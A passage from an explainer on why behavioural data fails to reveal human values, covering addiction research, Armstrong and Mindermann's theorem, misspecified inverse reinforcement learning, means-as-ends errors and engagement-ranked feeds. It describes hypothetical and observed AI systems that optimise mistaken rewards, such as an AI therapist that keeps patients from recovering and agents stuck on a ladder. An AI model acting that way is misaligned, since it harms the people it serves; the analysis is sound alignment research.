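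Experiments on learning provide more direct tests. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat normally learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Redish predicted that blocking would not happen with cocaine, because the drug always produces an error signal. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction in rats and found that blocking did happen, which counts against the simplest version of the model.

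Another of Redish's predictions has more support. Once an animal has learned that a cue signals an ordinary reward, it has a burst of dopamine at the cue but none when the reward arrives. Redish predicted that cocaine would cause a burst at both points. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling addiction, reports that researchers have found this double response in animals taking cocaine, but that results in humans are less clear. The review adds that the model seems to imply that only drugs can be addictive, which makes compulsive gambling hard to explain.

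The model also has only one estimate of what the drug is worth, so it can't easily describe a person who eagerly chooses a drug but rates it poorly. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* calls this combination the "self-described mistake" and says that earlier formal models of addiction had not explained it. Redish now favours a broader view, in which each person has several decision-making systems and addiction can result from a failure in any of them. He also separates why someone keeps taking a drug from whether they should stop, and his models address only the first question.

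### When drug use serves something the person cares about

The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who used to work in a clinic with people who had personality disorders and addictions, thinks it is a serious error to assume that an addict's choices never reflect their values. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), she argues that no single theory explains every case. Some people take drugs to cope with suffering, and some to harm themselves or even to die. Others think of themselves as addicts and don't know who they would be otherwise. Cravings, denial, poverty and brain pathology can all play a part, in different combinations for different people.

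Pickard starts from ordinary drug use, which is usually easy to understand. In *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she says that people take drugs because they bring pleasure, relieve pain and boredom, sharpen the mind and make it easier to be with others. In her account, drug use becomes addiction when it persists despite evident and severe harm, so that it "counts profoundly against a person's own good", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *We’re Thinking About Addiction Entirely Wrong*. The benefits may still be real. Someone who drinks every night to dull their grief gets relief that matters to them, even if the drinking is ruining their life. It would be a mistake to infer that they value drinking for its own sake or to treat each drink as a malfunction. An assistant that only made alcohol harder to get would take away their relief without helping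 with the grief.

Pickard gives two reasons for thinking addicts keep a good deal of control. At her clinic, patients signed a contract promising not to use drugs and to call other members of their group if they were struggling. They carried it all week, and it helped many of them. She argues that a piece of paper could not have helped if a brain disease were compelling them to use drugs. She also cites research showing that people and animals tend to give up drugs when they have a worthwhile alternative.

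This is good evidence against the idea that addicts have no choice, but it is less useful for learning what they value. A rational addict would also take a better alternative. So would Redish's simulated addicts, if the alternative were large enough, and he suggests this may be why treatment programmes have had some success with vouchers for patients who stay off cocaine. Bernheim and Rangel would expect a contract to help some people because, when a cue has triggered an urge, it reminds them of what they care about.

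People can also value being an addict. In an excerpt from the book, Pickard describes an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked smokers in the week they quit whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, and half of those were still not smoking six months later. Everyone who had called themselves a smoker had relapsed. Those who called themselves ex-smokers may have been more determined from the start, but Pickard reports that larger studies also link a non-addict identity with staying off drugs. She suggests that identifying as an addict could likewise keep people using drugs. Someone who understands their life and finds their friends through being an addict has a reason to keep doing what addicts do.

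The hardest case Pickard discusses is a cocaine user called Jake, whom the physician Gabor Maté quotes in a book about his patients. Jake says that cocaine is his life, that he cares about it more than about his loved ones and that he wouldn't know how to live without it. Pickard believes him about what he values and doesn't think he is in denial, but she thinks that, for his own sake, he ought to value other things. In her view, what is good for people depends partly on what they think makes life worthwhile, but they can be wrong about what is good for them.

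So a system that inferred from Jake's behaviour that he values cocaine would be right about his current values, but Pickard would still say that giving him more was bad for him. The same inference would be wrong about another drug user who is in denial and no longer recognises how much they value the things they are losing to drugs. She thinks the only way to tell these cases apart is to talk to the person at length and take what they say seriously, without necessarily believing all of it.

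One person's drug use may also need more than one explanation. A smoker might light the first cigarette of the day to stop feeling ill, the second because lunch outside with a friend is the best part of the working day, and the third because someone on television was smoking. The log records the three cigarettes but not the reasons for them. A system that treated all three as evidence of what the smoker values would help them smoke more, while one that treated all three as mistakes might lead them to give up the lunches.

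## Why more behavioural data does not reveal values

A longer log might not tell these three cigarettes apart. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the extreme case, in which an observer has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes the usual practical obstacles, and he thinks it remains wide open.

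The table is a complete policy, so it gives what Bob would do in every possible situation. It includes what he would do after meeting fifty former smokers and what he would say if his daughter asked whether he regretted smoking. If an observer has read the whole table and still doesn't know what Bob values, they need something other than more data about his behaviour.

A machine that perfectly followed a table of what a person would do in every situation would also copy the person's mistakes. That is good enough for matching a human expert. A machine meant to do better must sometimes depart from the table, and Christiano points out that it needs a model of the person's mistakes to know where, which makes that model "the main affair". For example, if Bob's smoking is a mistake and his morning coffee isn't, the machine should help him quit smoking and leave the coffee alone.

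The table's predictions are already perfect, and they stay perfect whichever entries someone labels as mistakes, so researchers can't use the usual method of testing predictions to check the labels. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing everything they do. Simple theories of error have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people choose fairly well, but he doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the brain as a whole is optimising wouldn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which Bob doesn't want an assistant to maximise.

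### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the complete table is compatible with every possible set of values. They explain a person's behaviour with a pair, made up of a reward function and a behavioural model that turns it into a policy. A pair fits the person if it produces exactly the policy in the table. Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some behavioural model p turns R into π. The proof takes three steps:

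1. A behavioural model is any function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy.
2. Let p be the function that returns π whichever reward function it takes in.
3. Then p returns π when it takes in R, so the pair fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial. Its important assumption is in step 1, which allows people to be irrational in any way, including by ignoring their own values. They also show that if a behavioural model can produce the policy from at least one reward function, that reward function can be paired with the model to explain the policy. An observer who has settled on a model will therefore usually find values that fit the person's behaviour, but finding them doesn't show that the model is right.

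Suppose the smoker lights up in nine situations out of ten, and the exception is when his sister's baby is in the room. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three very simple pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. Applied to the smoker, they look like this:

| What he values | Reward for what he does | Reward for the alternative | How he chooses | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
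|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | By a fixed rule | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Exactly what he does | 1 | 0 | Always takes the better option | Offer him cigarettes unless the baby is there |
| The opposite of what he does | −1 | 0 | Always takes the worse option | Press cigarettes on him only when the baby is there |

All three explanations predict his behaviour perfectly. In one, he values exactly what he does, which is close to Samuelson's idea that preferring something just means choosing it. Another, in which he values the opposite, is absurd, but no entry in the table of his behaviour contradicts it.

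An assistant that can't rule out any of these reward functions might do serious damage. Its *regret* is the reward the person misses because the assistant didn't do what was best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

For any reward function R, the best plan under R is the worst under its opposite, −R, because every gain under one is an equal loss under the other. An assistant's regret is the reward it misses by not following the best plan, so its regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best plan and the worst. At least one of them must be half that gap or more. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to offer a smoker a cigarette, where each option is worth between −1 and 1 to him. If it always offers,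 it could lose 2 units, the most possible. If it tosses a coin, it averages 0 when it could have had 1, so it loses 1 unit on average whether he loves cigarettes or hates them, and no other rule has a better worst case.

This bound applies to an assistant that makes no assumptions. Anyone who rejects the idea that the smoker secretly wants to smoke near the baby is already making an assumption.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

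Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might expect the same preference to get rid of the smoker who always chooses what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument goes as follows:

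1. Any pair that fits the smoker yields his policy with one short instruction, which is to apply the behavioural model to the reward function. So no fitting pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. One of them is "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the action with the highest reward".
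3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the smoker can be.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these instructions takes 100 bits. Then every explanation that fits is at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate ones are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

If we reverse the sign of the smoker's real reward function, and also reverse the behavioural model so that he pursues whatever has the lowest score, the predicted behaviour stays the same. Describing the two reversals takes only a few extra bits, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether he wants to be healthy or ill.

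Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how much stronger, and for whom. It would also have to include many decisions about what counts as a bias, and the policy doesn't contain those decisions.

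This part of the argument is only semi-formal, and its conclusion is a conjecture. It has no precise definition of a "reasonable" explanation, since anyone who could give one would have come close to solving the original problem. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is enormously long. The results hold for languages in which the instructions assumed to be short really are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

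Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not identify the true explanation. The true explanation would then be roughly as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity could not distinguish between them, though it would no longer favour the degenerate ones. Whether or not the conjecture holds, simplicity also cannot distinguish the true explanation from the sign-reversed one.

Other versions of the preference for simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that degenerate explanations still do well. Requiring the reward function and the behavioural model to be equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as a smoker who follows a fixed rule in half of all situations and values whatever he does in the rest. Requiring one behavioural model for everybody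 would not be enough either. It would exclude the fixed rule, because a model that doesn't depend on people's values can't account for differences between people. But "always takes the better option" and "always takes the worse option" would each still fit everyone's behaviour.

### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

Ng and Russell had already found that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what is best for the person. More varied data can remove some of the rest. If the corner shop closes and the smoker goes straight to another one, an observer can conclude that he wanted the cigarettes and not the walk.

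That conclusion depends on assuming that he goes where he can get what he values. Without it, he might hate cigarettes and go to the nearest place that sells them because he always takes the worst option. Closing more shops wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the complete table already covers every shop that could close. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

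Inferring values from behaviour also requires a normative assumption, such as the softmax rule, under which people choose better options more often. Adopting one rules out most of the competing explanations of the behaviour, so the next question is how accurate the assumption has to be.

### Slightly wrong models and very wrong values

A behavioural model is *misspecified* if it is wrong about the relation between people's values and their choices. In practice, every such model is misspecified. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of that relation would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

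*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works out how much error the standard models can tolerate. A model on which people always choose the best option tolerates none. The softmax rule tolerates much more if the observer only wants to know which policy would be best for the person. The person's choices can then follow almost any pattern, provided that in every situation they take the best option more often than any inferior one. This helps with inferring the values of people who make occasional slips, but a smoker who smokes nine times in ten and would rather not violates the condition, because they take the inferior option more often.

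None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred values aren't guaranteed to be even roughly correct when these errors are small. They had written in 2023 that small errors would presumably lead to roughly correct values. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. A distance of 0.5 is already very large, and the standard models can't guarantee a smaller error however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

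Suppose, for example, that an analyst thinks the smoker multiplies rewards by 0.90 for each day of delay, when the real figure is 0.91. The analyst could take any reward function that fits the smoker's behaviour and add a reward of 900 for checking into a clinic and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the next day. At the analyst's figure the two additions cancel out, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the altered function fits the behaviour as well as the original. But at the real figure they lower the value of the stay by 10, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. A system that later planned for the smoker with the correct discount factor might then keep him out of a clinic that would have helped. If the added numbers were a thousand times larger, they would lower the value of the stay by 10,000, and the analyst's error would still be only 0.01.

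A reward of 900 for checking in is clearly implausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding implausible reward functions in advance might avoid some of their results. This is promising, but the analyst would have to be sure that the true reward function was not excluded too. The theorem also shows only that the error could be large, not that it usually will be.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone with a faint preference for smoking might smoke 51% of the time, and someone with a faint preference against it 49%. Their behaviour is almost the same, but they rank the options in opposite orders. Getting a faint preference wrong does little harm. However, a rate of 51% could also come from someone who cares a great deal about smoking but chooses very erratically, and getting that person's preference wrong could do considerable harm.

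### The gym member and the card collector

An observer can have exactly the right behavioural model and still be unable to learn enough about what a person values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose plans are time-inconsistent. Its main example is a *hyperbolic* discounter, who gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + t).

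Suppose a person who discounts future costs and benefits is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits of having exercised are worth 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 for going home. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home, and a sophisticated person never buys it.

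Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, a different reward function would have led to the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts consistently. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data from that environment and knows precisely how the person discounts. We can see it by comparing the naive gym member with an invented card collector, who likes owning a membership card, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it:

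| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Score for buying (going home = 0) | Score for exercising once a member (going home = 0) | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym member | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise, worth 13 |
| Card collector | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home, worth 1 |

If the member and the collector both choose by the softmax rule, they buy memberships equally often and skip the gym equally often. An assistant should encourage the member to exercise and leave the collector alone, but it can't tell which is which from their visits.

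The observer could tell them apart in other circumstances, for instance by offering the benefits of exercise in a pill, which only the gym member would want. This ambiguity is therefore milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the right data can reduce it. But the observer would still need to know that the person is a naive hyperbolic discounter. Someone would also have to decide that the best plan is the one that looks best without discounting, which is another normative assumption.

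### When better models do bring better inferences

Some results are less discouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether improving a behavioural model reliably improves the inferred values, and reaches two conclusions.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard a driver presses a pedal. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding a bias at exactly the actions in the data. It is as if the driver were strongly drawn to pressing the pedal 31.62% of the way down, but not 31.61% or 31.63%, and the observer had recorded 31.62%. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right.

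The good conclusion is that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks along with the error in the model:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D measures how far the person's actual behaviour is from what the model predicts for someone with that person's true values, averaged over the situations they encounter. The constant c reflects how sharply action probabilities depend on values. Halving D halves the bound. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly rules out odd reversals in how people's choices respond to their values. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better should never lead them to switch to vanilla.

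Hong and colleagues then tested how errors in the assumed model of a person affect estimates of what that person wants, both in simulations and with real people. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. They first assumed a near-perfect pilot, then gradually changed the model to match how people really play. The estimate of the pad's position kept improving, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

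This is evidence that work on human biases can help. But the experimenters had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and could check it because they had placed the pad themselves. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. In the experiment, only the pad's position was unknown, so rewards could not cancel out as they do in the clinic example. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions, which puts a reward function with tiny values close to its opposite, even though the two rank everything in reverse order.

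The bound is also hard to use on someone like Bob, because calculating D requires knowing his true values. Suppose Bob would rather not smoke, and the softmax rule predicts that someone with that preference will smoke 10% of the time. He smokes 90% of the time, so D is about 1.76, which is large. The observer misses this because they fit the model by assuming that Bob likes smoking, and the fitted model predicts his 90% exactly. Its low forecasting error therefore doesn't show that D is small.

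People who are still learning pose a related problem, because their early choices may be poor guides to what they want. Hong and colleagues simulated a pilot who had not finished training, and again found that smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem more generally. It considers learners whose choices approach the softmax rule over time, and learners who are *no-regret*, meaning roughly that their average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. It proves that some methods of inference have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The positive results depend on assuming that the person is getting better at pursuing what they value, whereas someone becoming addicted may be getting worse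 at it.

### Mistaking means for ends

A behavioural model can easily mistake a means for an end, and the mistake could be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

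Marklund and colleagues show that an assistant that confuses the two can cause the worst possible outcome, even though it pushes Alice towards things she chooses. Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. Each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds with only a small probability ε. The system can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it goes straight back to the ordinary state.

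Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. Heading for the goal every time earns an average of ε(M − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the system wrongly values the stepping stone at 5, because people seem to want to get there. With that value, heading for the goal earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The system therefore stays there for ever, and the person loses 1 unit at every step, the lowest average possible.

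The problem in the example arises because the person can rarely get what they really want, but can easily repeat a step towards it that takes effort. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may start by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, and gradually extend the time. An AI that learned to value these short successes for their own sake could keep asking for one minute indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more of them.

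Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a reward function learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The usual method of learning rewards is prone to this mistake. It shows people pairs of short clips and assumes they prefer the clip containing more reward. But people also care about where a clip is heading, so they will prefer one that ends near the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose on this basis between single steps from the same starting point, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward. In their three-state example, this leads to the worst outcome even with unlimited data. The faulty reward function also predicts these choices as well as any model could, so testing it on more of the same comparisons would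 not expose the mistake.

A better model of how people choose can reveal what they value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour by the reward in it plus the reward they expect to follow. If people do choose this way, a system can infer their goals even when their beliefs about the future are wrong. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that the system can learn the rewards and the expectations together from the same kind of choices. This advance comes from changing the assumption about how people choose. But a system may never separate means from ends perfectly, and Marklund and colleagues show that in environments like their example, even slightly confusing the two can be enough to produce the worst outcome.

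### Do people already share the missing assumptions?

People often agree about what someone else wants. Nearly everyone who watched a man search his pockets outside his front door would conclude that he wants to get in. If the same behaviour is compatible with any set of values, this agreement needs explaining. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute it to normative assumptions that people share but did not learn from observation. If they are right, we could try to give machines the same assumptions.

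This is the best reply to the theorem, and language models have made it more plausible since the theorem was published. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind recalled an old worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and knocks down a house of cards. She no longer expects a robot to make that mistake through ignorance, because Google's model Gemini can infer that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. Her concern is that developers train systems on a reward learned from human feedback, which may differ from what the model can infer people want.

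One remedy is to ask the model what people want and use the answer. Dragan thinks this is promising, but she described a model whose answer depended on how the question was worded. She asked whether it would merely make people think they were happy if making them truly happy were very costly. Its answer was no when she asked for an explanation and yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

A model's success at this doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The model was trained on a huge number of sentences in which people say what they and others want, and it learned to predict what people would say about a new case. Treating those predictions as facts about values means assuming that people are usually right about what they and others want. That assumption seems safe for the house of cards.

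Relying on shared assumptions to infer values from behaviour is less safe where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other studies, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. Addiction is one subject on which people lack shared assumptions. Becker and Murphy, Bernheim and Rangel, and Pickard are all well informed, but they would disagree about which of a smoker's cigarettes were mistakes.

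### Evidence from inside the mind

The theorem is about behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might still reveal values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility with an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Winning the hand has exactly opposite values for her under these two motives.

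Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs in her head. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other version estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both versions produce the same action, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants to win the money.

Studying the brain's mechanism reveals a person's values only if we know what its parts represent. A brain doesn't come with labels such as "chance of winning", so a scientist has to infer what each pattern of activity represents, usually from what accompanies it in the person's surroundings and behaviour. Even a correct account of the mechanism leaves a choice of sign. If a circuit picks the option with the highest signal, we could say either that the signal stands for value and the person pursues value, or that it stands for harm and the person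 pursues harm, because the wiring is the same in both cases. We naturally choose the more charitable reading, but that choice is a normative assumption.

We can still learn a great deal from evidence about internal states if we make some modest assumptions. Robinson and Berridge could separate wanting from liking in rats because they looked at dopamine and facial expressions as well as at what the rats pursued. A brain scan might likewise show that a smoker has a strong urge to smoke but gets little pleasure from it, which a record of his cigarettes could not establish. Someone who measures value by pleasure would then call his next cigarette a mistake, but someone who measures it by what the smoker approves of on reflection would still have to find out what he thinks of smoking.

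## When feeds and assistants treat behaviour as value

Social media companies record what each user clicks, how long each video stays on the screen and which posts draw a comment. They use these records to predict what the user will do next, then decide what to show based on those predictions. Developers of chat assistants have similar records, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

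### How a feed scores a post

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how a feed chooses its posts, following an account by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. It then narrows what may be millions of remaining posts down to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user, and gives each one a score. Finally it adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the whole screen. A simplified version of the score is:

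score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like the post. The system estimates it mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. Likes, comments, shares and viewing time are recorded behaviour, called *engagement signals*. The three penalties depend on the kind of post, not on what the user will do. Real systems use more signals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter's ranking predicted ten types of engagement that year, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

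Suppose the feed has to order two posts. One is a cousin's holiday photos, and the other is a stranger's insulting post about a politician the user supports. With some invented forecasts, and viewing time in minutes, the scores are:

| | Weight | Forecast for photos | Forecast for insult | Points for photos | Points for insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
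| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | | 0.95 | 1.75 |

The feed puts the insult first. The forecasts of behaviour could all be right, since the user may well be more likely to comment on the insult, if only to tell the stranger off. The assumption that the user wants what they engage with enters through the weights. Engineers can check the forecasts against what the user does, but they can't tell from a record of comments whether a comment is worth three likes, or worth anything to the person who wrote it. If a designer decided that most comments are quarrels and changed their weight from 3 to −3, the photos would score 0.65 and the insult 0.55. The photos would then come first, though the forecasts would be just as accurate as before.

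The weights therefore function as a behavioural model. Platforms test their rankings by showing different versions to different users and measuring which version brings more of them back. But coming back is also behaviour, and people can keep coming back to things they don't value, as some smokers do when they buy cigarettes every evening.

### The pantry and the tired radiologist

None of this is a mistake if the company only wants people to click, comment and watch. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) covers companies and hospitals that want something else. It defines an *inversion problem* as a task that requires knowing the mental state behind a behaviour when the data contain only the behaviour. Someone then has to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state.

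Inferring what people value from their clicks has been compared to using sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but they need to know the speed of sound in the water to turn that time into a distance. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. The speed varies with the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and the crew can't work it out just by timing more echoes. Clicks also need interpreting, but this is less obvious than with echo times because clicks already look like preferences.

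Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more food. Its maker wants the owner to be happy with it in the long run, so that they will buy another or recommend it to friends. The pantry works well in many ways. The milk never runs out, and the pantry sometimes orders a new food that the owner turns out to love. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to keep only a few small bags in the house to limit how many they ate. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those, so the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

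The pantry's orders help make its forecasts come true, because the owner eats more when there is more on the shelf. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the same loop in social media. What users do becomes training data, the trained algorithm determines what they see, and what they see affects what they do next. Lerman also argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more consistent, so a system that learns from behaviour will favour them. Lerman offers this as a framework for research and does not test it, but it fits the pantry well. The best evidence of what the owner wanted was that they bought only small bags, and there was no more of that evidence once the pantry took over the shopping.

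Kleinberg and colleagues find the same problem in software that reads X-rays. Developers usually train it on radiologists' verdicts, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. But radiologists get tired, and research suggests that their errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. If a radiologist misses 8 fractures in 100 in the morning and 10 in 100 in the evening, software that predicts the verdicts perfectly will miss the same fractures.

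Telling the software the time of day would improve its predictions, since it could also forecast the radiologist's extra misses in the evening. To help patients, the hospital would have to ask it for the verdict the radiologist would have given in the morning, whatever the time of day. This relies on the normative assumption that rested verdicts are better than tired ones, which nobody is likely to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no medical software that corrected for tiredness, and that developers typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

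It is harder to say which of the pantry owner's choices should count. Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, but accept that nobody can measure a person's true preferences. They add that quick, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, especially when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. So an algorithm can't assume that the slower choice is the one the person values. In another example, a robot baseball umpire learns from human umpires' calls and ends up with an oval strike zone. Anyone can see that the robot is wrong because the rulebook defines the zone as a rectangle. There is no such written standard for checking an algorithm's conclusion about how many Doritos someone should want.

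Engineers often build systems that balance several aims, as a route planner balances travel time against fuel. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this technique doesn't solve an inversion problem, because it can only balance things that are in the data. The feed's formula already combines seven quantities, and none of them measures whether the user is glad to have seen the post. Suppose the pantry's maker adds cost, variety and calories to its aims. The pantry can find the best compromise for any set of weights, but the right weights depend on how much this owner minds the calories. A teenage athlete and a middle-aged person trying to lose weight might empty the same bags. If the maker sets the weights by looking at what each of them eats, the pantry will operate as if neither minds. The maker would learn more by asking them whether they regret it, but the missing information would then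 come from their answers, not from balancing the aims.

### Facebook's posts and friend suggestions

If quick behaviour is a worse guide to what people want than slow behaviour, algorithms that learn from quick behaviour should serve people worse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) by measuring favouritism towards people's own racial or religious group.

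The researchers started with a laboratory experiment in which participants chose films recommended by strangers. They randomly gave the strangers names that suggested either the participant's own group or another one, and made some participants choose in a hurry. They then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried choices, and had both rank films for the same test users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices put recommendations from a user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the one trained on unhurried choices. In a second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places.

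Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which users mostly scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users said in a separate survey that they deliberate more about these suggestions. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on video calls. They went through the first 60 items in their feeds and rated the posts that came from people, on a scale from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). The interviewers noted the apparent race of each person who had posted.

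Among posts that users said they wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race an average of 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21). Friend suggestions shown to 436 users had no detectable favouritism, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 0.19 places. A repeat of the study with 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed favoured the user's own religion by 1.11 places (standard error 0.40). The estimate for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, which could easily have been zero, but the smaller sample can't rule out an effect of up to 0.84 places.

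The users' own ratings showed little sign of the same favouritism. Users may have been hiding it, but the researchers had not told them what the study was about, and none of the 50 American participants they asked to guess mentioned race. So News Feed seems to favour users' own groups more than the users say they want. The effect on any one post is small, though it matters more near the top of the feed, since many people read only the first few posts.

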